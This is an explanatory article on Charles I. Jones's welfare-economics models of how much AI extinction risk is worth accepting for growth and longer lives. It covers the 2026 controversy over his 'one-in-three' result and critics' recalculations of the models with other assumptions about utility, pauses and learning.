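# Reception and criticism of Charles I. Jones's economic models of AI existential risk

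## What did Jones claim, and did he endorse a one-in-three chance of extinction?

Charles I. (Chad) Jones is an economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business who studies long-run economic growth. Since 2023 he has written two papers on AI's existential risk, which in both means the probability that AI causes human extinction. They apply standard welfare economics, which weighs gains and losses in people's well-being. "The A.I. Dilemma" is about how much of this risk is worth accepting for faster growth, and the later paper is about how much a country should spend to reduce it.

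In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) wrote that AI could do more for living standards than electricity or the internet, and that it could also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The dilemma arises because an AI capable of producing such gains seems to him the most likely to be capable of such harm.

One sentence in the paper, about a one-in-three chance of ending human existence, drew wide attention in June 2026, when Jones was about to join the AI developer Anthropic. The sentence's meaning depends on the model that produced it.

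### The first model: how long to run AI

Jones imagines a social planner who maximises everyone's total expected welfare. The planner has an AI that raises economic growth, g, to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of running the AI also carries a risk of extinction, δ. The planner chooses only the number of years to run it, T. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Death counts as zero welfare. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T measures how heavily the planner uses AI, and a result such as "40 years" is not a forecast.

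In Jones's model, one more year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a chance δ of human extinction. To compare the two, Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which is what people or governments pay per death avoided when they reduce small risks. In the United States this is about $10 million, or about $250,000 per remaining year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

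Jones writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c). Here u(c) is the utility function, a formula that turns a person's consumption into a number for how well off they are, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The planner keeps the AI running while δ × v(c) is smaller than g, and stops when

v(c) = g/δ.

Population size drops out of the calculation because it scales the gain and the loss equally. The discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight given to future welfare declines, also drops out.

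As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When γ = 1 (log utility), utility rises without limit but ever more slowly, and v(c) = 6 + ln c if today's consumption is set to 1. With an annual risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and v has to rise from 6 to 10. That requires ln c = 4, or consumption about 55 times today's, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so the chance of extinction is about 33%, or one in three.

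With γ = 2, the same steps give v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
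| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

All three rows assume an annual risk of 1%. At 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on in any of the rows. Doubling the assumed risk therefore takes the log-utility planner from 40 years of AI to none. Jones writes that both risk values are "completely made up".

The same formula implies that people's views on AI will depend on how rich they are. In a poor country, extra consumption is worth a lot and v(c) is low, so risking AI for the sake of growth looks better to people there than to a well-off Californian.

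### The second model: adopt or refuse

In Jones's second model the planner makes one decision, to adopt AI or to refuse it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction, which Jones also writes as δ, and the whole of it falls at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year from then on instead of 2%, and AI may lower the death rate too. What Jones calculates is a risk cutoff, the highest one-time risk at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare:

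cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if nothing goes wrong).

When γ = 2, for example, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 for the average American today. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Utility is bounded in this way for every γ above 1. The planner adds up utility over all future years at an effective discount rate of 2%, of which 1% reflects impatience net of births and 1% reflects deaths. The total is 325 without AI and about 342 with 10% growth. For this 5% gain, the planner will accept at most a 4.9% chance of losing everything.

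If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate drops to 1.5%, the total rises to about 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Almost all of the increase comes from the extra years of life, because the ceiling on utility limits how good each year can get but not how many years people live. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk.

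| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The columns for infinite consumption describe a singularity, in which growth accelerates so much that consumption becomes infinite at once. For γ = 2 this hardly changes the answer. Utility rises only from 6 to 7, which justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, and ordinary growth of 2% would close part of that gap anyway, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%. At γ = 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones writes of that result, "This strikes me as unappealing", and adds that economists mostly work with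 γ above 1.

His last set of results assumes a planner who discounts the future less. At γ = 2, if AI brings a singularity but no medical progress, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91% because the planner gives more weight to the longer lives of all future generations. This section does not assess whether γ = 2 is the right choice or whether the mortality result holds.

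### Reception before 2026

Jones first posted the paper in April 2023, and readers on a rationalist forum immediately discussed it. At least one compared its risk cutoff to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of catastrophe a person would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson put his own as high as 2%. Jones's cutoffs are also maximum acceptable risks, but in return for growth and health, and several are far higher. Some readers doubted that the mathematics added anything, because they thought the important quantities were unknown. They took the result to mean only that people who see little value in enormous wealth will not risk much to get it.

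Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series at Princeton, hosted Jones on 26 May. The organisers' summary already included the one-in-three result and a warning that it was "highly sensitive" to risk aversion, which γ measures. Jones invited comments on version 0.7 of the paper, a draft dated 12 September 2023. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November, and the quotation that later circulated matches that text.

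Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, summarised the paper for non-economists on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. Houlden also extended the analysis to the option of pausing, and thought the paper might influence how policymakers weigh growth against existential risk. The peer-reviewed version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024.

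*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, rebuilds Jones's second model and finds that the cutoffs change substantially. Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate, which the post calls "silly" because an AI that doubles lifespans could surely affect births too. The blogger replaced births and deaths with a single population growth rate and let AI raise it from 1% to 2% a year. This raised the accepted one-time risk from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. When each addition to the population counted for less than the one before, the accepted risk fell to 36% or 8%, depending on how steep the decline was. The blogger then compared these figures with published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which had a median of 25% by the blogger's own count, and asked whether the planner would therefore go ahead with AI as it stands.

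That question shows a sympathetic reader using the cutoffs as a test that real AI might pass, a use Jones had warned against. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article first published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) in May 2024, reported his caution that the results neither predict nor prescribe anything. In the same article, Jones called the one-in-three result "surprising" and worried about who would make the decision. He said entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and so may be more willing to gamble.

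### The dispute of June 2026

In 2026 Jones took leave from Stanford to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, responded with a post that was little more than a quotation from Jones (Miotti 2026, *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*). In the quoted sentence, Jones writes that "with log utility it is optimal" to accept a gamble with a one-in-three chance that humanity ends and a two-in-three chance that living standards rise 55-fold. The post was circulating by 25 June.

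The quotation is accurate, and Miotti kept the condition about log utility in it. Russian-language coverage dropped the condition when restating the claim. Kovalenko (2026), in *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Focus, quoted the sentence in full but then explained it as Jones's belief that a 33% chance of humanity's death is acceptable because AI may bring an economic boom. In the headline *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ*, PlayGround.ru reported that an Anthropic economist had called the risk of human extinction "optimal". Both reports were secondhand. Kovalenko drew on an article in Futurism, and PlayGround.ru credited the *Financial Times* with bringing Jones's research to attention.

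Nothing in Jones's paper presents accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction as his advice. Much of the confusion comes from the word "optimal". Calling a gamble optimal usually means recommending it, but Jones uses the word for the choice that gives the highest expected utility for a planner with a particular utility function, facing particular numbers. The one-in-three figure depends on both log utility and an annual risk of 1%. Directly below it, Jones doubles the annual risk and reports that the same planner should shut the AI down immediately. He says in the introduction that he is not offering "an exact answer" to whether AI should go ahead, and he repeats the disclaimer in the conclusion.

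Jones's defenders can overstate his distance from the one-in-three figure. He used "unappealing" for the planner who accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. In the paper, he described the 33% result only as "remarkably unconcerned" with existential risk. The result was worth publishing because log utility is a standard choice in much of economics, not an exotic case he set up to reject.

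The clearest evidence of Jones's own view comes from a talk he gave nine months before the dispute, so he was not replying to Miotti or the news sites. In the transcript, published by the San Francisco Fed as *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he said the log utility result had taught him something about himself: "there's no way I would take a one in three chance". He added that with γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or half a percent. (The 2023 paper has 4.9% and 1.9%.) In his slides from the month before, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), he listed the 33% with an exclamation mark and asked in brackets whether entrepreneurs are perhaps not very risk averse. He seems to have come to think that log utility doesn't describe his own attitude to risk.

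So the charge that he endorsed a one-in-three chance of extinction for the sake of growth is false. There is some truth in a weaker charge, that he was open to a one-in-four chance if AI also halved the death rate. Jones discussed that case in the same San Francisco talk, saying that he had thought of himself as "a half a percent person" but now "maybe I should be a 25% chance". He immediately added that nobody should take such a risk if it is avoidable and that the 25% should be reduced as far as possible. Still, 25% will not much reassure a reader appalled by one in three, and this time the figure comes from γ = 3, the most cautious setting in his tables.

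Kovalenko also quoted an objection from social media that is more fundamental than the misreading. One user wrote that extinction is unlike poker, where a player who makes good bets can lose a hand and still come out ahead in the long run. Economists do apply expected utility to one-time choices, so this difference does not by itself refute the model. But the objection is related to a point Jones had conceded in 2023. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Jones wrote that many people feel the first is much worse, and that a model reflecting this view could produce lower cutoffs.

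Kovalenko argued that Jones's outlook suits his employer, Anthropic, because public worry about catastrophe lets the company claim moral superiority over its rivals and makes its products sound more powerful than they are. Tiku (2026) reports a more careful version of this concern in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a *Washington Post* article about Jones and two other professors who had recently joined Anthropic or Google. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, compared such jobs to working for Exxon and hoping to write freely about climate change. He said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new technology employers would not let them publish, though he named no firms. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation studying AI's effect on workers, was more hopeful. She expected the new hires to push for the release of more data, and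 thought the public would lose out if they could not speak freely. Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI that July. Anthropic said that he serves on it as an independent expert.

This bears on what Jones publishes from now on, but it can't count against the 2023 paper, which he wrote about three years before the move and which carries the statement "Nothing to disclose". In San Francisco he argued that the leading laboratories should agree to slow down. He also argued for a very large tax on the chips that train AI models, perhaps ten times their price, which Anthropic and other companies would pay and governments would spend on safety research.

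## Do the assumptions about utility and the value of life hold up?

Most of Jones's cautious results need γ above 1, the range in which utility has an upper limit. Evidence on what people pay for their own safety doesn't clearly support this assumption.

### How fast does extra consumption lose its value?

Danial Lashkari (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made this check in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting that July. (The title slide misprints the year as 2023.) He used the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. In Jones's framework,

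elasticity = γ + 1/v.

The income elasticity of the value of life is γ + 1/v. The γ term reflects that a richer person values each dollar less, and the 1/v term reflects that a richer person has more utility to lose by dying. With v at 6, 1/v is about 0.17. Lashkari put published estimates of the elasticity at 0.5 to 1, which implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. Jones's γ of 2 implies an elasticity of about 2.2.

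Lashkari's slides don't show what such a low γ would do to Jones's results, and Jones gives no figures for it in his first model, but the effect can be calculated from his formulas. With γ = 0.5, matching v = 6 today gives u = 4 + 2√c. The value of a year of life is then v = 2 + 4/√c, which falls as people get richer. At an annual risk of 1%, the planner stops using AI when v reaches 10. Because v starts at 6 and falls, the planner never stops, and extinction becomes almost certain. Expected utility after T years is 4e^(−0.01T) + 2e^(0.04T), which rises without limit. After 500 years of AI, the chance that anyone is still alive is below 1%, yet the planner still wants another year. Doubling the annual risk to 2% makes the log-utility planner refuse AI altogether, but with γ = 0.5 the outcome changes only if the annual risk is 5% or more.

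Jones gives two reasons for preferring γ above 1. A large economic literature favors such values, and lower values lead a planner to accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, the result he called unappealing. The second reason is a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it provides little evidence about how people actually value money and life.

A paper on Lashkari's own list of sources offers better support. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2004) estimated the value of life in the United States for every tenth year of that period. They found that its elasticity with respect to national income per person was 1.5 to 1.7, well above the range on the slide. At today's v, this implies a γ of about 1.3 to 1.5. Estimates from changes over time also seem to fit Jones's question better, because it is about a whole society getting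 richer.

The table shows what these values would mean. The rows for 0.5, 1.33 and 1.53 are calculations from Jones's formulas.

| Curvature (γ) | Elasticity it implies | First model: total chance of extinction | Second model: one-time risk cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | approaches 100% | 100% |
| 1 (log utility) | 1.17 | 33% | 35% |
| 1.33 | 1.5 | 10% | 14% |
| 1.53 | 1.7 | 7% | 10% |
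| 2 | 2.17 | 4% | 4.9% |

The first model assumes an annual risk of 1%, and the second assumes 10% growth with no change in the death rate. The cutoff in the log row is Jones's figure for γ = 1.01. With Costa and Kahn's numbers, the planner is still far more cautious than under log utility, but accepts about two to three times as much risk as under Jones's γ = 2.

The conflict in the evidence is older than Jones's papers. Louis Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, noted that financial behaviour points to a γ above 1, often well above, while labour and product markets gave value-of-life elasticities of only 0.5 to 0.6. Kaplow treated this as an anomaly in how people take risks in different markets, and found that even a γ below 1 was hard to reconcile with such low elasticities. The low estimates may therefore mean that the standard utility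 function doesn't describe these choices well, in which case they are weak evidence for γ = 0.5. They don't support Jones either, since he uses the same function.

None of these estimates can settle whether utility has a ceiling, because they describe people at existing incomes and the ceiling matters most at incomes nobody has ever had. Jones still set γ to 2 in his August 2025 slides, a month after Lashkari's discussion. His simulations vary the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending, but not γ.

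### Could new products raise the ceiling?

Even if γ is above 1, new products may raise the ceiling that Jones places on utility. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk he described as preliminary thoughts, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility levels off as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else, so some new products must have raised the ceiling. Other new products don't raise it, such as a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which gives people nothing that two ordinary loaves couldn't.

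In Trammell's formula, the ceiling on welfare per person rises in proportion to the number of products that can't easily replace one another. Consuming more of any one product brings sharply diminishing returns, but welfare per person can grow forever as new products arrive. Houlden noted in 2024 that this raises doubts about Jones's calibration, which keeps the ceiling fixed.

In the singularity result, with γ = 2 and Jones's fixed ceiling of 7, the risk cutoff is 7.1%. If the singularity also doubled the range of products at once, the ceiling would rise to 14, and Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 54%. This assumes that the range would have stayed the same without AI. Ordinary growth also brings new products, which would lower that figure by an unknown amount.

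The value-of-life estimates give some indication of how fast the ceiling rises. In Trammell's formula, v depends only on consumption per product. If the range of products grew as fast as consumption, v would stay constant and the elasticity would be 1. Costa and Kahn's higher estimates fit γ = 2 if the range grows about half as fast as consumption. The same data therefore fit either a γ of about 1.4 with a fixed ceiling or Jones's γ of 2 with a rising ceiling. If the second is right, Jones has the right curvature but underestimates the possible benefits of a singularity.

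Trammell thinks new products might also help explain a puzzle about saving. People act as if γ were high when they choose between risky and safe investments, and as if it were low when they save for a richer future. That makes sense if they expect to have more kinds of things to buy later. He does not claim this is the main explanation.

If new products keep raising the ceiling, a problem arises that the philosopher Toby Ord described in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024). Ord was struck that the discount rate drops out of Jones's first model, and he showed that this holds much more widely. If a technology would make life k times better permanently, it is worth cutting humanity's chance of survival to 1/k, whatever the discount rate and whatever path the population would have followed. Ord finds it quite believable that some technologies could make life ten times better, but "a little disconcerting"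 that this would be worth a 90% chance of extinction. The problem doesn't arise under Jones's fixed ceiling with γ = 2, because life can then get at most one-sixth better.

### Longer lives or more people?

Ord's result doesn't cover AI that lowers the death rate, because a lower death rate changes the population size. In that case, discounting matters a great deal. In Jones's 2023 paper, a planner who discounts the future very little will accept a one-time risk of more than 90% in return for a singularity and a halved death rate, even at γ = 3. A reader of the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* asked for an intuitive explanation of why caring more about the future should make a society take more risk.

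The explanation has more to do with births than with long lives. Jones holds the birth rate fixed while AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever. In his low-discounting case, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. One unit of welfare a year is then worth about 182 units in total without AI (1/0.0055) and 2,000 with it (1/0.0005), or 11 times as much. For a gain that large, the planner will accept roughly a 10-in-11 chance of losing everything. Most of the gain is the welfare of extra people, and only a small part comes from doubling everyone's lifespan.

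Jones saw that the fixed birth rate might worry readers and gave a second example to show that it is "not important". In this example, the same number of people are born each year, and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population once, and the cutoff is 50%. This supports his broader claim that longer lives can justify large risks, but the drop from 91% to 50% is important.

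The figure falls again in a later version of the model, which Houlden described. In that version, the planner can weight every generation equally while each person discounts their own later years at 1%. A life with a 1% yearly chance of death is then worth 50 years of undiscounted welfare, and one with a 0.5% chance is worth about 67. The longer life is worth a third more, which justifies a risk of 25%. Jones also gives 25% in his 2025 slides and says the figure holds if the planner's discount rate falls to zero. He seems to have moved away from the 90% result, which depended on how the 2023 version counted future people.

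Leaving future people out doesn't remove the mortality exception, though. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts only people alive now. If AI raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, their expected years of life would increase at any extinction risk below 97%. If it gave them only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

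Bostrom also gives a good reason to distrust such numbers. Few people, he writes, would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. Someone with 40 years left who refuses that bet values a second 40 years less than the first, so added years of life have their own diminishing returns. Jones's model allows for this only through discounting. In Bostrom's calculations, with a 3% discount rate and the assumption that waiting would not make AI safer, going ahead is still the better choice at a 20% risk but not at 50%.

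The effects of the blog post's changes to Jones's model also depend on how much weight additional people receive. The post gives conflicting results for the case where AI doubles population growth to 2% a year. Its closing list gives an accepted one-time risk of 52%, but the body gives the required chance of survival as "basically zero", which would mean accepting nearly any risk. Different discount rates probably explain the mismatch. At a 2% discount rate, welfare with AI becomes infinite and the planner accepts any risk, while at 3%, which matches Jones's baseline, the post's formula gives an accepted risk of about 54%.

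The post's 36% result is harder to explain. It comes from a version in which welfare depends on the logarithm of the population, but the formula in the post gives more than 50% for the same doubling of growth. The blogger also set today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the people alive today contribute nothing to welfare. Entering eight billion instead lowers the accepted risk to about 10%, with γ at 2 and a 3% discount rate. That is close to the 8% from the last version, where extra people add almost nothing, and to the 7.1% that Jones gets from infinite consumption without longer lives. So a planner who gives little weight to extra people accepts about as much risk as Jones's planner did before he added medical progress.

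### Objections on LessWrong

Other assumptions drew criticism as soon as the first draft appeared. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, shared the draft that April on the rationalist forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*.

Some commenters doubted that the mathematics added anything when so many of the inputs were unknown. Without it, though, few people would guess that infinite wealth justifies only a 7% risk, or that doubling the annual risk would cut the time a planner would run AI from 40 years to zero. But the mathematics can't determine which γ to use, and the results depend so much on γ that these commenters have a point.

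One commenter called it "laughably naïve" to assume that AI would benefit everyone equally. The paper does consider differences between rich and poor, but only in their starting consumption. With γ = 2 and an annual risk of 1%, the stopping point is 1.57 times today's average American consumption. By this calculation, someone living on half the average would want AI to run for about 11 years and would accept an 11% chance of extinction. Someone living on twice the average is already past the stopping point and would refuse AI entirely.

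This doesn't answer the commenter, because Jones gives everyone the same growth rate. Uneven gains would change his cutoffs. If a singularity made half the population infinitely rich and left the other half on its present path, the 7.1% cutoff would fall to 3.7%. Gains that went mainly to the poor would be worth more.

Another commenter complained that the paper ignores digital minds and the vast future that extinction would destroy, and so makes extinction look far too acceptable. The November 2023 version partly addresses the far future. If AI brings a singularity but does not lengthen lives, the risk cutoff falls towards zero as the effective discount rate does, because an endless future is at stake. This matches the commenter's conclusion, but the result reverses if AI also lengthens lives.

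Jones does leave out digital minds, but including them could make his planner less cautious. Houlden extended the first model to an AI that increases the population, and found that population growth directly offsets extinction risk. The planner stops when v = g/(δ − n), where n is the annual population growth from AI. If n is at least as large as the annual risk δ, the planner has no reason to stop. This could happen if the planner counted digital minds as people and expected AI to create them quickly. The commenter needs another premise to argue for caution, such as that humanity could create the same minds later at lower risk.

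### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

The same LessWrong discussion raised the question of whether extinction deserves a penalty beyond everyone's utility going to zero. Lashkari similarly asked on a slide whether human extinction equals the death of all individuals. According to Markus' Academy's summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture, he had already pointed out that his planner is indifferent between 10% of people dying and a 10% chance of everyone dying.

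In the second model, this result also relies on the assumption that births are proportional to the number of people alive. A population that loses a tenth of its members therefore permanently remains a tenth smaller than it would have been, whereas real populations can recover. In Jones's example with a fixed number of births each year, the loss of a tenth of the population would disappear within a lifetime, while extinction would end births permanently.

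Growiec and Prettner (2025) build this difference into a model of why people are impatient. They find that having children can offset the risk of individual death, partly or fully depending on the set-up, but can't offset the risk of extinction. This counts against the idea that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because the two are alike only for someone who cares about their own survival and not about whether anyone comes after them.

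Jones expected that treating extinction as worse would lower his cutoffs, but gave no figures. In his second model with γ = 2, if extinction is twice as bad as losing all the welfare that the model counts without AI, the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17%. If extinction is ten times as bad, the two cutoffs are 0.5% and 4%, so even doubling lifespans would no longer justify a 5% risk.

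## Is it a mistake to treat AI as a single decision to adopt or refuse?

In Jones's first model, everything happens at once, so the planner cannot reconsider later. His second allows only permanent adoption or permanent refusal. Neither model lets the planner wait for better evidence, slow down, or make AI safer before using it. Governments and companies can at least try to do all of these things, so a rule designed for a yes-or-no choice may lead them to a bad decision.

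### Growth without AI

Jones's first model also assumes no growth without AI, so consumption stays constant forever once the planner switches AI off. Houlden instead let the economy grow 2% a year whenever AI is off, and spread the extinction risk over the years when it is on. With 10% growth under AI and an annual risk of 1%, the best period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15. (Houlden's starting point was 37 years rather than Jones's 40 because Houlden used a γ of 1.01 instead of log utility.) With a more curved utility function, the planner would not use AI at all.

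Another year of AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10. Extinction also costs more, since it destroys a future that was going to get richer without AI. For log utility, the planner now stops when

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ,

where g₀ is ordinary growth, ρ is the discount rate and δ is the annual risk. The discount rate dropped out of Jones's version, but here it matters a great deal, as calculations from this rule show.

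| Log utility, annual risk of 1% | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No growth without AI (Jones) | 40 | 33% |
| 2% growth without AI, discount rate 5% | 16 | 15% |
| 2% growth without AI, discount rate 2% | 10 | 10% |
| 2% growth without AI, discount rate 1% | 0 | 0% |

The one-in-three result depends on log utility, a 1% annual risk and the assumption that nobody would ever get richer without AI. Once ordinary growth is included, the γ = 2 planner, who ran AI for four and a half years in Jones's version, refuses it at any discount rate below 7%. Houlden found that ordinary growth matters much less if AI brings 30% growth a year, because subtracting 2% from that hardly changes the comparison.

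### What a pause costs and what it buys

Houlden then let the planner pause for six months before adopting AI, which in this version brings 30% growth at an annual risk of 1%. During the pause, the economy grows at 2% and safety research lowers the later annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The effect on welfare ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. Houlden found that pausing raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or research achieved the larger cut in risk.

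Delaying AI lowers welfare in these models because people wait longer for the benefits, and the planner gives later benefits less weight. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, safe AI with 10% growth would raise total welfare from 325 to about 342. Each year of waiting shrinks that gain of 17 by about 4%. Half of this comes from discounting and half from ordinary growth, which makes people richer in the meantime and so less in need of what AI offers. A year's delay therefore lowers welfare by about 0.65 units, or 0.2% of the total.

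A larger risk needs a smaller proportional reduction to justify a year's delay. With a one-time risk of 4%, the delay is worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk by about 3% of its level, from 4% to 3.88%. With a one-time risk of 1%, the work has to remove about 18% of the risk. Under log utility, the planner has more growth to lose by waiting, so even a 4% risk has to fall by about 17% of its level to justify the delay.

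This seems to contradict Houlden, who found that pauses help most at low curvature. Houlden's log-utility planner goes on to run AI for decades after the pause, so a small cut in the annual risk adds up. A planner with γ = 2 runs it for only three or four years and has much less risk to remove. In Jones's second model, by contrast, everyone who adopts AI takes the whole risk, however cautious they are.

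Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, assuming that the annual risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original table, still in the post, shows pauses of 5 and 13 years at low curvature and none at higher curvature. In August 2025 Houlden added a note that the code had found a local optimum, a choice better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and that new code finds worthwhile pauses in more cases.

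Recalculating from Houlden's description supports the correction. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 4% and a risk that falls 10% a year, the best pause is about five years, though it raises welfare by only a quarter of a percent. The calculation also gives a gain of about 0.2% from a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk by a tenth. Houlden reported a loss for that case, and the note doesn't mention the six-month results, so they may need checking too.

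The bigger uncertainty is whether a pause makes AI safer. Houlden assumed that it does, but wrote that "merely pausing is unlikely to deliver safer AI" without investment in safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this dependence on safety investment and assumes that existing AI systems stay dangerous during a pause. If researchers learn nothing in that time, a pause only adds to the danger. If they learn quickly, it can help substantially. In one of the paper's examples, a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The benefit grows with the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

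How much is lost by waiting also depends on whose welfare counts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now, so the loss is large: about 170,000 people die every day, and a successful AI might have saved them. Bostrom still finds that some delay is usually best, typically a few years and under ten, unless the starting risk is low. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves too little if progress is very slow.

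### Waiting to find out

Even if safety research achieves nothing, people may learn how dangerous AI is by waiting. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), which Jones cites for the result that delaying adoption of a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if some of the costs are irreversible. Because a society can adopt the technology later but can't undo irreversible damage, it has reason to start slowly if evidence about the danger arrives over time, and to speed up only as that evidence proves reassuring.

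An example in Jones's second model shows how much this can matter. Suppose γ = 2, AI brings 10% growth, and the one-time risk is equally likely to be zero or 8%. The average risk is 4%, which is below Jones's cutoff of 4.9%, so his planner adopts AI immediately and expected welfare rises from 325 to 328. A planner who can first learn the true risk will adopt AI only if it is zero. If learning this takes a year, expected welfare rises to 333 instead. Waiting is still better than adopting immediately even if it takes 25 years.

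People learn about the harm from most technologies by seeing some of it, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Gradual adoption therefore helps only if people can use smaller failures, or tests on weaker systems, to reliably estimate the risk from stronger ones. If all the useful evidence comes from building the dangerous system itself, people learn nothing by waiting, and the choice looks more like the one Jones modelled.

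### Choosing the pace and the safety budget together

In the slides for his July 2025 discussion, Lashkari writes both of Jones's papers as the same problem, with the planner making only one of two choices in each. In "The A.I. Dilemma" the planner chooses T, how intensively to use AI, and the risk per unit of use is fixed. In the later paper on spending, the planner chooses x, how much to invest in safety, while AI development goes ahead regardless.

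Lashkari doubted that the two can be kept apart in practice, because most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI is developed. A rule that requires testing before release, for example, costs money and also slows the release. He sketched a version in which the planner chooses T and x every year:

V(z, s) = max [1 − π(x, z, s)] × (u(z − T − x) + β E[V(z′, s′)]).

V is the value of the future from now on, π is this year's chance of catastrophe, and β is the weight on next year. The slide doesn't define z and s, but z can be read as the resources available this year and s as what society knows about the danger. AI development and safety work both use resources that people could have consumed, and both affect next year's z and s. The planner can therefore go slowly this year, learn more about the danger, and choose again next year.

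This describes the decision better than either of Jones's models does, but Lashkari gave no solution or numbers. A solution would require guesses about how fast safety spending lowers the risk, how fast evidence arrives, and how much both depend on building more capable AI. Jones's simpler models avoid most of these guesses.

### Using a cutoff more than once

AI arrives as a series of systems, so society may face the adoption decision many times. The blogger who rebuilt Jones's second model feared that if a society applied such cutoffs at several turning points, and the gains from population growth were large enough, its repeated gambles would guarantee ruin.

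A society that accepts a new 4.9% risk at each of 14 turning points is more likely than not to be extinct by the end, but a planner who follows Jones's model correctly would not do this. At γ = 2 and with no change in the death rate, welfare can rise from 325 to at most 350, however good AI gets. The planner accepts a gamble only if it raises expected welfare, and so will refuse further ones as the remaining gain shrinks. If the gambles come in quick succession, their combined risk cannot exceed 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%, which is also Jones's cutoff for a singularity. If AI could eventually abolish natural death, the limit would be about 54%.

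No such limit exists under log utility, or if AI can keep raising population growth, so the blogger's fear is justified in those cases. It is also justified if people use the cutoff carelessly. For example, the developer of each new system might promise to double lifespans and compare its risk with the full 29% cutoff for 10% growth and a halved death rate. Society would then accept the risk several times for a benefit it can receive only once.

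### Jones's answer

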